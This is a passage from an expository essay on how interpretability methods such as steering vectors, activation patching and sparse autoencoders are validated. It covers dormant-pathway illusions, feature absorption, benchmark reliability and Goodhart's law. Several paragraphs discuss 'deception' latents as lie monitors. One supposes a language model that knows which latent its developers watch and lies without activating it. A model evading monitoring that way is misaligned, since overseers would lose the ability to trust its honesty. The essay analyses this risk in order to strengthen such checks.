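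The fifth step can fail, but like the earlier test of a deception direction, it can't reveal a mistake in the description. In an invented example, the description of sycophancy mentions praising the user's work but leaves out that the praise is undeserved. Steering raises the rate of praise from 10% to 50% for bad poems and from 50% to 90% for good ones. The judge's sycophancy scores rise sharply, but praise rises by 40 points for both kinds of poem, so the vector promotes praise in general.

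Chen and colleagues ran several checks outside the pipeline. They compared the judge's scores with those of human raters, which can catch a judge that misapplies the marking scheme. Raters who work from the same idea of the trait may not notice if that idea is wrong, so Chen and colleagues' comparison with established outside benchmarks is more useful for finding that error. They also fine-tuned models on new data and found that shifts along a persona vector correlated strongly with changes in the trait. The training data, not the vector, caused those changes, so the correlation wasn't built in. But the judge still measured the trait, and if both the vector and the judge's score tracked praise instead of the intended trait, they would still correlate well.

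Later researchers used the same pipeline to extract ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that people can combine them by simple arithmetic. A set like this allows a better check, because adding the extraversion vector should raise extraversion on an existing personality test and leave conscientiousness roughly unchanged.

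### A direction that works by waking another

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a researcher's proposal that a network stores some variable. It then trains a direction so that patching along it makes the network behave as if the variable had changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a direction can pass the patching test even if the network doesn't use it to store the variable.

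Patching along a direction $v$ of length one changes only the part of the activations that lies along it:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \left(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\right) v$$

Their toy network turns a number $x$ into three activations, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which is always $x$. The network ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero, so only $h_3$ seems to carry the number.

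An input of 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from an input of 5 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve $h_3$, changes the activations to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had overwritten the input. This happens because the patch converts the difference between the inputs in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, into a change in $h_2$, which affects the output but never varies on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the $h_1$ direction causally disconnected and the $h_2$ direction dormant. Patching along either one alone would not change the output.

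Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary, John and the shop. Earlier work on how the model chooses a name had found that some attention heads (the units that move information between words) write a signal about the repeated name's position, which later heads read. A feedforward layer between them contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to look for a position direction in this layer's 3,072 hidden activations. The next matrix compresses these to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. These dimensions are called its nullspace.

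Without patching, the odds that the model picks the correct name over the wrong one are about 33 to 1. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logarithm of those odds. A reduction of 100% makes the odds even, and a larger reduction means the wrong name is more likely on average.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
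|---|---|---|
| The whole feedforward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the feedforward layer had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer. Removing the part of the direction that the next matrix ignores eliminated most of that effect, even though that part has no effect of its own and removing it should have made little difference. This check can also support a direction, as it did for the one in the residual stream, which kept nearly all of its effect. A separate calculation from the heads that read the signal also produced a direction that worked.

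The result from Makelov and colleagues also bears on a common method for editing facts, which makes a minimal change to one layer's weights to alter, for example, the city where a model places the Eiffel Tower. Other researchers had found that this method works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so the edit may work by activating a normally dormant pathway.

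### Whether the illusory structure is real

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The toy network shows why the objection has some force. The contribution of any direction to the output is the amount of the activations along it times the weight that the output gives it. For the supposedly illusory direction, this is

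$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{2}} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{2}} = x$$

which is the entire output. The same calculation for $h_3$ also gives $x$. Both can be true because a third direction, $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, contributes $-x$ and cancels one of them. Someone who described the hidden layer in rotated coordinates could treat the "illusory" direction as the real carrier and divide the rest into a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this themselves in a footnote, and say that the labels in the toy example are artificial.

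They think GPT-2 is different because a similar change of coordinates would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as a feedforward layer and the residual stream. Their analysis also implies that almost any feedforward layer between two components that pass a signal will contain such a direction. It is hard to believe that all these layers carry the signal while cancelling it out.

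Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, considers the structure mathematically real but sees its importance as an open question, since it isn't clear that a pathway no input could ever open is relevant to how a network works. That seems the right question, and the answer depends on what someone wants to know. A researcher explaining why GPT-2 writes "Mary" can ignore a route that no sentence uses, but the route matters to someone studying what an attacker could do by editing activations.

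On either side's view, a successful patch is not enough to locate the signal. DAS searches for the largest patching effect, so a good score on the training sentences partly reflects that search. Testing on new sentences helps to rule out memorisation, but a patch that works through a dormant route may succeed on them just as well. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list the absence of dormant parallel circuits among the assumptions behind activation patching, and want researchers to state it openly. Researchers can test this assumption by removing the nullspace part, as Makelov and colleagues did.

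### What "knocked out" means

Researchers who measure a circuit's faithfulness must choose what replaces everything outside it. Joseph Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that a circuit's score can change substantially with this choice. Joshi and colleagues cite the same work as an example of circuits that are brittle when the inputs change.

The choice can matter, as in a small invented network whose output is $a \times b$. Component $a$ is +1 when the first name is correct and −1 when the second is, and the two cases are equally common. Component $b$ detects that the sentence contains two names, so it is 1 on every sentence of this kind. Performance is the average output in the correct direction, so the full network scores 1, and a network with both components knocked out scores 0. The proposed circuit contains only $a$.

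| Replacement for $b$ | Value of $b$ | Faithfulness of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Its average over sentences with two names | 1 | 1 |
| Its average over general web text | 0.2 | 0.2 |

None of these scores is wrong. Using the average over sentences with two names as the replacement tests whether $a$ is enough to choose between the names when the network already has information about the kind of sentence. Using zero tests whether $a$ is enough without that information. Bridgman would have said that the three scores define three different concepts of faithfulness. A realist can say instead that each score measures a different property of the circuit, but she then has to say which property she means before she calls the circuit faithful. If she chooses the replacement after seeing the scores, the circuit's apparent success is partly due to that choice.

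### Steering as a contest

Practical tasks compare methods on something people might want done. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with two such tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, a language model wrote texts with and without each of 500 concepts. For steering, each method was used to try to make the studied model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

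A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently, and AxBench combined the three by their harmonic mean:

$$\text{rating} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{s_{\text{concept}}} + \dfrac{1}{s_{\text{instruction}}} + \dfrac{1}{s_{\text{fluency}}}}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore fails, however clearly it expresses the concept.

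| Method | Average steering rating (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for the task | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 |

For detecting concepts, the difference between averages had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.695 for SAEs and 0.5 for guessing. SAE latents therefore carried some information about the concepts, but the difference between averages did much better without needing a dictionary.

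Part of this gap may arise because the same description of each concept was used to generate the training texts and to guide the judge. The difference-in-means method computes its direction from those texts, and a prompt asks for the concept directly, so both methods can follow any peculiarity in the description. The SAE's directions were trained without the description. If a latent labelled "baseball" actually promotes sport in general, the SAE gets a low concept score even though the latent steers effectively towards sport.

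### New labels for the same latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested roughly this possibility. They used the tags that users put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", as labels from people who had never seen the SAE. For each latent in Gemma-2-9B, they measured the share of words in each post that activated the latent, and looked for the tag that best matched this share. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little apparent influence on the output, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum.

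Jørgensen and Hansen then steered the model on 20 instructions per pair, trying 20 strengths. They picked the best strength for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all latents. They scored that strength on instructions they hadn't used to pick it, which removes the score inflation from choosing the luckiest of 20 results. They also tuned their pipeline on one layer and seven forums, leaving another layer and four forums for testing.

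With the new labels, SAE steering on several forums came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that AxBench had used as a reference. It was still worse than prompting, but the gap mostly closed on the concept score alone. This suggests that the latents usually did promote the topic in the label, while making the rest of the answer somewhat worse. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model.

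The result most relevant to circularity is that steering worked nearly as well without the filter for influence on the output, when the labels came only from correlations between latents and tags. The labelling did not require a latent that is active on posts about baseball to make the model write about baseball, so the steering result is real evidence for those labels.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result doesn't quite reverse AxBench's, because the two studies chose concepts differently. AxBench started with a list of concepts and tested each method on them. Jørgensen and Hansen started with the latents and kept the best-fitting pairs of latent and topic, so a topic with no good latent was left out. Their topics were also simpler, and prompting improved on them too. AxBench is more relevant to an engineer who needs to steer towards a particular concept, while the newer study is better evidence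 on whether well-labelled latents have the effects their labels suggest.

The judge model was another source of error. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that fully matched the label but got a concept score of zero. In a small trial, Danish students scored somewhat more generously than the judge model, though the trial showed no clear bias towards one method.

### Probes and a change of plan at Google DeepMind

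Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks for Gemma-2-9B as another test of whether SAEs are useful. They trained one set of probes on the model's own activations and another on SAE latents, and varied the conditions to include few examples, unequal classes and wrong labels. According to Peng and colleagues, the SAE added no predictive power in any of these settings.

Peng and colleagues explain that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. That is true, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because a probe with only a few labelled examples could still gain from a better set of coordinates. If one latent stood for "basketball player", a handful of names might be enough to find it, while a probe on thousands of raw activations would be more likely to fit noise. The test with scarce data was therefore a fair one, and it didn't show that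 SAEs had found the right units.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Peng and colleagues describe this as a response to the probing and steering results. The DeepMind team had also reported that probes on SAE latents were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Peng and colleagues also list a negative result from 2024 on using SAEs to remove a model's knowledge of biosecurity-related topics.

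In December 2025, a group led by Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the patching paper, went further and proposed a "pragmatic" programme of choosing practical problems and measuring progress on them. The group judged that the attempt to reverse-engineer whole models had made too little progress towards its nearer goals. Joshi and colleagues note that this attitude has a long history in philosophy and in earlier work on explaining machine learning. They think pragmatists still need causal reasoning, because success on a measurable task doesn't show when the same method will succeed elsewhere.

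### Finding concepts nobody listed

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results are a poor guide to what SAEs are good for, because in each case a person names the concept first and the method has to act on it. Prompts and probes suit this job. They help much less when someone doesn't know which concepts to ask about, whereas an SAE produces a long list of candidates.

Their main example is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical summaries of texts, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and used their labels as hypotheses. These latents included protest, economic inequality and "how to" questions. The same method applied to speeches in the US Congress produced "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress", but also less promising hypotheses, such as people called Katie or Kathryn.

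A researcher can test a hypothesis of this kind without the SAE by asking people to mark which new headlines involve protest and checking whether those headlines attract more clicks. If they do, she has learned something about headlines, whether or not the summaries contained a distinct internal state for protest. This success would therefore support using SAEs to generate hypotheses, but it would not be evidence for or against realism about features.

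A claim about a language model's own computation requires the concept to be in the model as well as in the world. Peng and colleagues count among the positive results Anthropic's work on the "biology" of language models, which looks for the concepts a model uses when it adds numbers or plans the second line of a poem. If a latent labelled "rabbit" is active before the model writes a line ending in "rabbit", a researcher still needs to change the latent and see whether the line changes. The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains why an SAE can be useful despite the AxBench results, but it doesn't replace this intervention.

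### Does usefulness settle reality?

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering would confirm the "ground truth" label of a latent, because steering is a causal experiment. The argument has some appeal. If thousands of latents changed the output as their labels predict, at ordinary steering strengths and on new instructions, it would be an odd coincidence for none of them to have anything to do with how the model works.

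AxBench's ranking shows why usefulness can't be the whole test. Prompting ranked first, although using it involves no claim about the inside of the network. It works because developers train models to follow instructions, and people can use it without knowing which directions it affects. If a higher steering score meant a more real feature, ReFT-r1's direction would be more real than the difference between averages, but it may simply have had more training at producing the effect. The dormant route in GPT-2 is a clearer case. Patching along that direction rarely switched the answer, but it removed almost half of the model's preference for the correct name, even though the layer normally contributes almost nothing to that preference.

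The reverse mistake is to conclude that a latent isn't real because it isn't useful. A network might store a quantity across several latents, so that changing one has no visible effect. This remains a possible explanation for the results from Menon and colleagues' counting network. A network might also use a direction for a purpose that nobody thought to measure.

A pragmatist can keep the word "real" by adopting Dennett's account of real patterns, on which a pattern is real if it reduces the computation needed for prediction. But steering scores mostly measure control, and an intervention can control a system without helping to predict its normal behavior. For example, a mechanic can stop an engine by blocking its exhaust, but engines don't normally stop that way.

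To show that a model uses a direction, a researcher has to study what the model does when she isn't pushing its activations along that direction. She can check that activations vary along the direction on ordinary text, that removing this variation weakens the behaviour, and that the effect survives when she removes any part of the direction that later weights map to zero. Solinsky and Pakhomov's latents for plural nouns pass the second check, since removing them made the model choose singular verbs. These checks exclude directions that work only when someone pushes activations along them, but they don't pick out a unique dictionary, because two dictionaries can contain different directions that both pass.

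How much this matters depends on what the method is used for. A developer who subtracts a vector to make a chatbot less sycophantic can measure sycophancy before and after, and may not care why the vector works. But if she concludes that the chatbot is telling the truth because its "deception" latent is inactive, she is assuming that the model uses that latent whenever it lies. Showing that turning up the latent makes the model lie does little to support that assumption.

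## What happens when methods are chosen and tuned by their own scores

A developer who treats an inactive "deception" latent as a sign of honesty is also trusting whoever chose its SAE. Laboratories usually train many SAEs, compare their scores and keep the best, and they choose penalties, activation functions and dictionary sizes in the same way. A score that was a fair guide for choosing among the first few SAEs can become a poor guide after years of such selection.

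Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed the problem in monetary policy. In 1975 he wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019).

### Four ways for a measure to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018. The simplest, which they called regressional, is the selection of lucky errors along with high scores. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone will get some tall people who can't play. If target and error both follow bell curves with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\xi^2$, a candidate whose score is $m$ points above average is better than average by only

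$$\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\xi^2}\, m$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent advantage is luck. Someone who knows how noisy the score is can correct for this, but the correction is harder when extreme errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the errors have a thick enough tail, higher scores among the top candidates go with *lower* quality. This is because an extremely high score probably reflects an extreme error, while a fairly high score may reflect real merit. Label scores for latents are a regressional case, since most of the ten best latents on one draw of texts were not among the best on another.

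In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the measure beyond the range where it tracks the target. Sparsity seems to behave like this. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) tested how well single latents in Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B detect a word's first letter. In the first half of the model, the best SAEs had about 25 to 50 active latents per token. Latents in sparser SAEs were usually right when active but missed many words, while those in denser SAEs caught more words but raised more false alarms. The best setting varied by letter, so the researchers warn against inferring an ideal sparsity from these results.

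*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the causal variant of Goodhart's law as a non-causal relationship between measure and goal, so changing one may not change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that scores answers may learn to favour length, and training against its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Sparsity and correctness could be related in a similar way. If each of a network's features occurs in few texts, a dictionary that finds those features will have few active latents, but an SAE can also reduce the number of active latents in ways that make the dictionary worse.

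The adversarial variant needs an opponent who manipulates the measure. A language model would be one if it knew that its developers were monitoring a certain latent and found a way to lie without activating it. The known failures of SAEs don't require an opponent, because an SAE has no aims and its training only reduces its loss.

### Why sparsity rewards the wrong latent

Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues identified and named, is the clearest example of how a lower loss can produce a worse dictionary. It arises when one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a network with directions for "short" and "starts with S" would use both on that word. An SAE with a latent for each should also activate both, but the sparsity objective rewards it for activating only one.

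Suppose an SAE reads 100 words that begin with S. Twenty common words have latents of their own and make up 60 of the 100, and "short" accounts for 5 of those 60. (These figures are invented.)

| Dictionary | "Starts with S" latent active | Single-word latents active | Total | S words that the general latent detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing absorbed | 100 | 60 | 160 | 100% |
| "Short" absorbed | 95 | 60 | 155 | 95% |
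| All twenty words absorbed | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |

All three dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly. The last one is the sparsest, and its "starts with S" latent misses most of the words that start with S.

The reconstruction stays perfect because the SAE moves the missing direction into the more specific latent. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length one, and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The general latent responds to $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and adds $f_1$ to the reconstruction. The specific latent responds to $f_2$ and adds $f_2 + \delta f_1$. On the word "short", their activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

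$$(1-\delta)\, f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

So $\delta$ cancels out of the reconstruction but not out of the penalty. If a share $p$ of inputs have both features and a share $q$ have only the general one, the average penalty is proportional to

$$p\,(2 - \delta) + q$$

which is lowest at full absorption. This version penalises the activations alone, so one might suspect that the saving comes from lengthening the specific latent's direction. It doesn't. If the loss also multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, the cost of the word "short" is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls, from 2 to about 1.41.

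Absorption lowers the loss from the first step, however small the weight on the sparsity penalty, because the reconstruction is equally good at every $\delta$. Absorption therefore fits the causal variant better than the extremal one, since sparsity can start to go wrong without being pushed to an extreme.

The proof covers only one family of weights, and training might have produced others, so Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data. The data contained four perpendicular features, and the SAE had four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present. The other two latents were unaffected. The data were sparse and linear, as SAEs assume, and the dictionary was the right size, so the hierarchy alone caused the failure.

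Real features probably vary in strength, which can make absorption partial. When the researchers varied the strength of feature 0, its latent sometimes stayed on but much more weakly, at 0.22 instead of 1.00 in one example. A milder form of absorption appeared even when feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases.

### First letters in Gemma

Spelling is useful for testing this in a real model because we can tell which words begin with S without an SAE. Gemma-2-2B can also name a word's first letter when given a few examples in the prompt. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe for each letter, compared it with the SAE latent whose direction was most similar, and found that no SAE matched the probes.

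Latent 6510 in one of the SAEs looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 activates on "short" instead, and on variants such as "SHORT". Its direction has a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times latent 6510's usual activation, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 usually does.

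The researchers' ablations show that the model was using the "starts with S" direction on "short", even though the "starts with S" latent, 6510, was off. Setting latent 1085 to zero on "short" damaged the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the part of latent 1085's direction that pointed along the probe, zeroing what was left had no significant effect. These results count against the alternative explanation that the network's own category leaves out "short" and the label on latent 6510 is slightly wrong.

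The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and some they trained on Qwen and Llama models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, since it counts a case only if the main latents are completely off and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. The method stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

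Anyone who checks latent 6510 by reading the texts that activate it will mostly see words beginning with S, and will have no reason to look for "short". The same could happen with a latent for deception. If an SAE also has a latent for insider trading, its loss may be lower when the "deception" latent stays off during insider trading, one of the times a developer would most want it on. Absorption is another possible reason why the deception-labelled latents were inactive in DeLeeuw and colleagues' lying games.

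### Do better reconstructions make better dictionaries?

Researchers have presented most new SAE designs as giving more accurate reconstruction for the same number of active latents. *SAEBench* checks whether that improvement carries over to other measures. It compares over 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight tests, including label scores, absorption, and the RAVEL test of changing one fact about a city without changing others.

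The gains did not reliably carry over. With fewer than 100 active latents, a design called BatchTopK had the best trade-off on Gemma-2-2B, and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven. Yet in the usual range of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests, including absorption. Their training requires both the whole dictionary and a small part of it alone to reconstruct the activations. The small part has too few latents to give every word its own, so the general latent has to stay active on "short". This probably explains the lower absorption, but it also makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

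Dictionary size produced a similar conflict. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and label scores generally improved. Absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. A lab that chose a dictionary by its reconstruction and label scores would therefore tend to choose one whose general latents more often fail to fire when they should.

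Reconstruction scores are still somewhat informative. The traditional ReLU design had the worst reconstruction, and other designs beat it on five of the eight tests. *SAEBench* calls the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction necessary but not sufficient, which seems fair. The ranking of designs also depends on the model. The Matryoshka SAEs' advantage on one test of separating concepts disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

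### Checking the benchmark

A broader set of tests helps only if the tests are good. David Chanin, who worked on both the absorption paper and SAEBench, later examined six of SAEBench's measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin recommends abandoning two of them, both among the five tests that Matryoshka SAEs had won.

In spurious correlation removal, a researcher trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then turns off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias goes away. In targeted probe perturbation, the researcher turns off the latents tied to one category and checks whether the probe for that category loses more accuracy than the probes for related categories. When Chanin turned off 500 latents at a time, SAEs scored lower on both tests the longer they had been trained.

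He also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so he could calculate how accurately each of 35 trained SAEs recovered them. For comparison, he built a perfect SAE from the true directions. At its standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above the perfect one. With 500 latents turned off, its scores correlated at −0.64 with the accuracy of the directions, so a laboratory that selected SAEs by this score would have tended to pick worse dictionaries. In this setting the score was a bad guide before anyone optimised it, so this isn't strictly a Goodhart effect.

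Sparse probing did better because its scores rose with the accuracy of the directions, but the scores reached a ceiling early. When the probes could use 16 latents, they classified single planted features with over 99% accuracy on nearly every SAE, while the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Researchers more often want to compare SAEs that differ in one small setting. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design on Gemma-2-2B with three random seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. The variants differed by more than chance would explain on only seven. On several of the others, each seed produced a different winner, so a researcher who ran the test once would have reported a winner that was due to luck. This is another example of regressional Goodhart, and averaging over seeds would reduce it.

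Four of the seven measures that worked were measures of reconstruction. Reconstruction gives clear, repeatable rankings, while most tests closer to what people care about are too noisy to detect a small improvement. This may be a large part of why researchers keep optimising reconstruction, even though they know it is an imperfect guide.

Chanin acknowledges that a measure which passes his checks could still be wrong about a language model, whose features nobody knows.

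### What papers offer as evidence

People have less reason to tune a method to a score if a high score doesn't get the paper accepted. Lin and Liu chose ten interpretability papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing, including those by Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues, to see how they support causal claims. One person coded every paper for whether it states its identification assumptions, the conditions (such as the absence of dormant routes) under which its experiment would single out the mechanism it names.

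None of the ten papers had a section on the assumptions behind causal claims, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true. Three did this in part, with caveats. The other two distinguished the score from the assumptions, and both were about how such methods fail.

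Ten papers are enough to show that well-known work in several branches of the field leaves these assumptions unstated, but not how common the omission is. If a quarter of all interpretability papers had such a section, ten papers picked at random would all lack one about 6% of the time ($0.75^{10} \approx 0.06$). Five out of ten is compatible with a true share between about 19% and 81%. Both calculations assume random selection, but Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and say that their counts aren't estimates of prevalence.

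Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who saw only each paper's title, abstract and details such as the venue and year. The coders again found no section on identification assumptions in any paper. Lin and Liu call this the robust part of their findings, but it is the weakest part of the extension, because coders who couldn't see the body of a paper were almost certain to find no such section, whatever the paper contained.

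The coders also disagreed often. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for 57% of papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.43 for whether a paper used a validation score in place of assumptions, and the number of papers that did so was 19 or 26 of the 30, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement about disclosure strengthens their case, since clear statements would have been easy to code. That may be so, but vague coding rules or missing text would also have led coders to disagree.

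Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on these counts. They want any paper that makes a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They expect some researchers to object that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, and they reply that papers without causal claims would be exempt. They also take seriously the objection that sections on assumptions would turn into boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers learn to tell real tests from checklists. That suggestion is sensible but hard to follow.

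### Inspection or benchmarks

*Reflections on Qualitative Research* argues that interpretability relies on numbers too early. Biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells, and Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is still at that earlier stage. They criticise papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then carefully measure it. They call this a kind of cargo-cult science, because the care goes into the measurement, while the doubtful step is the claim that the metric tracks the property. They had made a similar mistake in their own work. Tanh regularisation, a change to dictionary training, looked promising in the summary statistics, and they realised that the statistics were misleading only when they inspected individual latents.

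For qualitative work, Olah and Jermyn propose a different standard, which they call the signal of structure. An observation is trustworthy if it shows a pattern too intricate to be noise and researchers can rule out every source other than the thing being studied. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells met this standard, since no flaw in a microscope could have produced the patterns he drew. By contrast, some maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier look structured mostly because the photograph is. Similarly, a latent whose strongest examples all contain one word may reflect the structure of the text, as the word detectors in random networks do.

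Feature absorption is some evidence that both inspection and measurement are useful. Sparsity improves as absorption increases and reconstruction need not suffer, so finding the problem required a close look at one latent and the word "short". But the usual inspection, reading the examples that activate a latent most strongly, would have missed it, and only a systematic measurement could show that it occurred in hundreds of SAEs.

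Christopher Potts, who helped create AxBench, sympathises with the case for free exploration but worries about its effects. He began his career in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program is still a "program" more than 30 years after its launch. He argues that without benchmarks, a field follows fashion. Well-known groups get attention whatever they do, while an outsider with an unusual idea has no agreed way to show that it works. A good result on a shared test at least gets people to consider the idea. Potts accepts that benchmarks can also lead people to refine old ideas instead of trying new ones, so he suggests replacing benchmarks often. His group built AxBench in a few months on a small budget, and he thinks a company like Anthropic could afford a new version every week.

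Replacing tests often would weaken most Goodhart effects, because researchers would have less time to tune their methods to each one. But it wouldn't make the tests valid. Spurious correlation removal was a new test in 2025, and it took a separate study with artificial data to expose its faults.

Avoiding benchmarks doesn't remove the pressure to optimise either. Potts observes that supervision enters SAE training even though people call it unsupervised, meaning that nobody specifies which concepts to find. When an SAE doesn't find what researchers expect, they adjust the settings and train again. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, judged settings partly by whether the resulting latents looked interpretable. This is reasonable, but it makes the researcher's impression the measure. If she retrains an SAE twenty times and keeps the version whose latents look most sensible, the fact that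 they look sensible is weak evidence that the network uses those concepts. She could get better evidence by writing down predictions before the first run, such as which words should activate a latent and what should happen when she removes it, and testing them only after she has chosen the final SAE.
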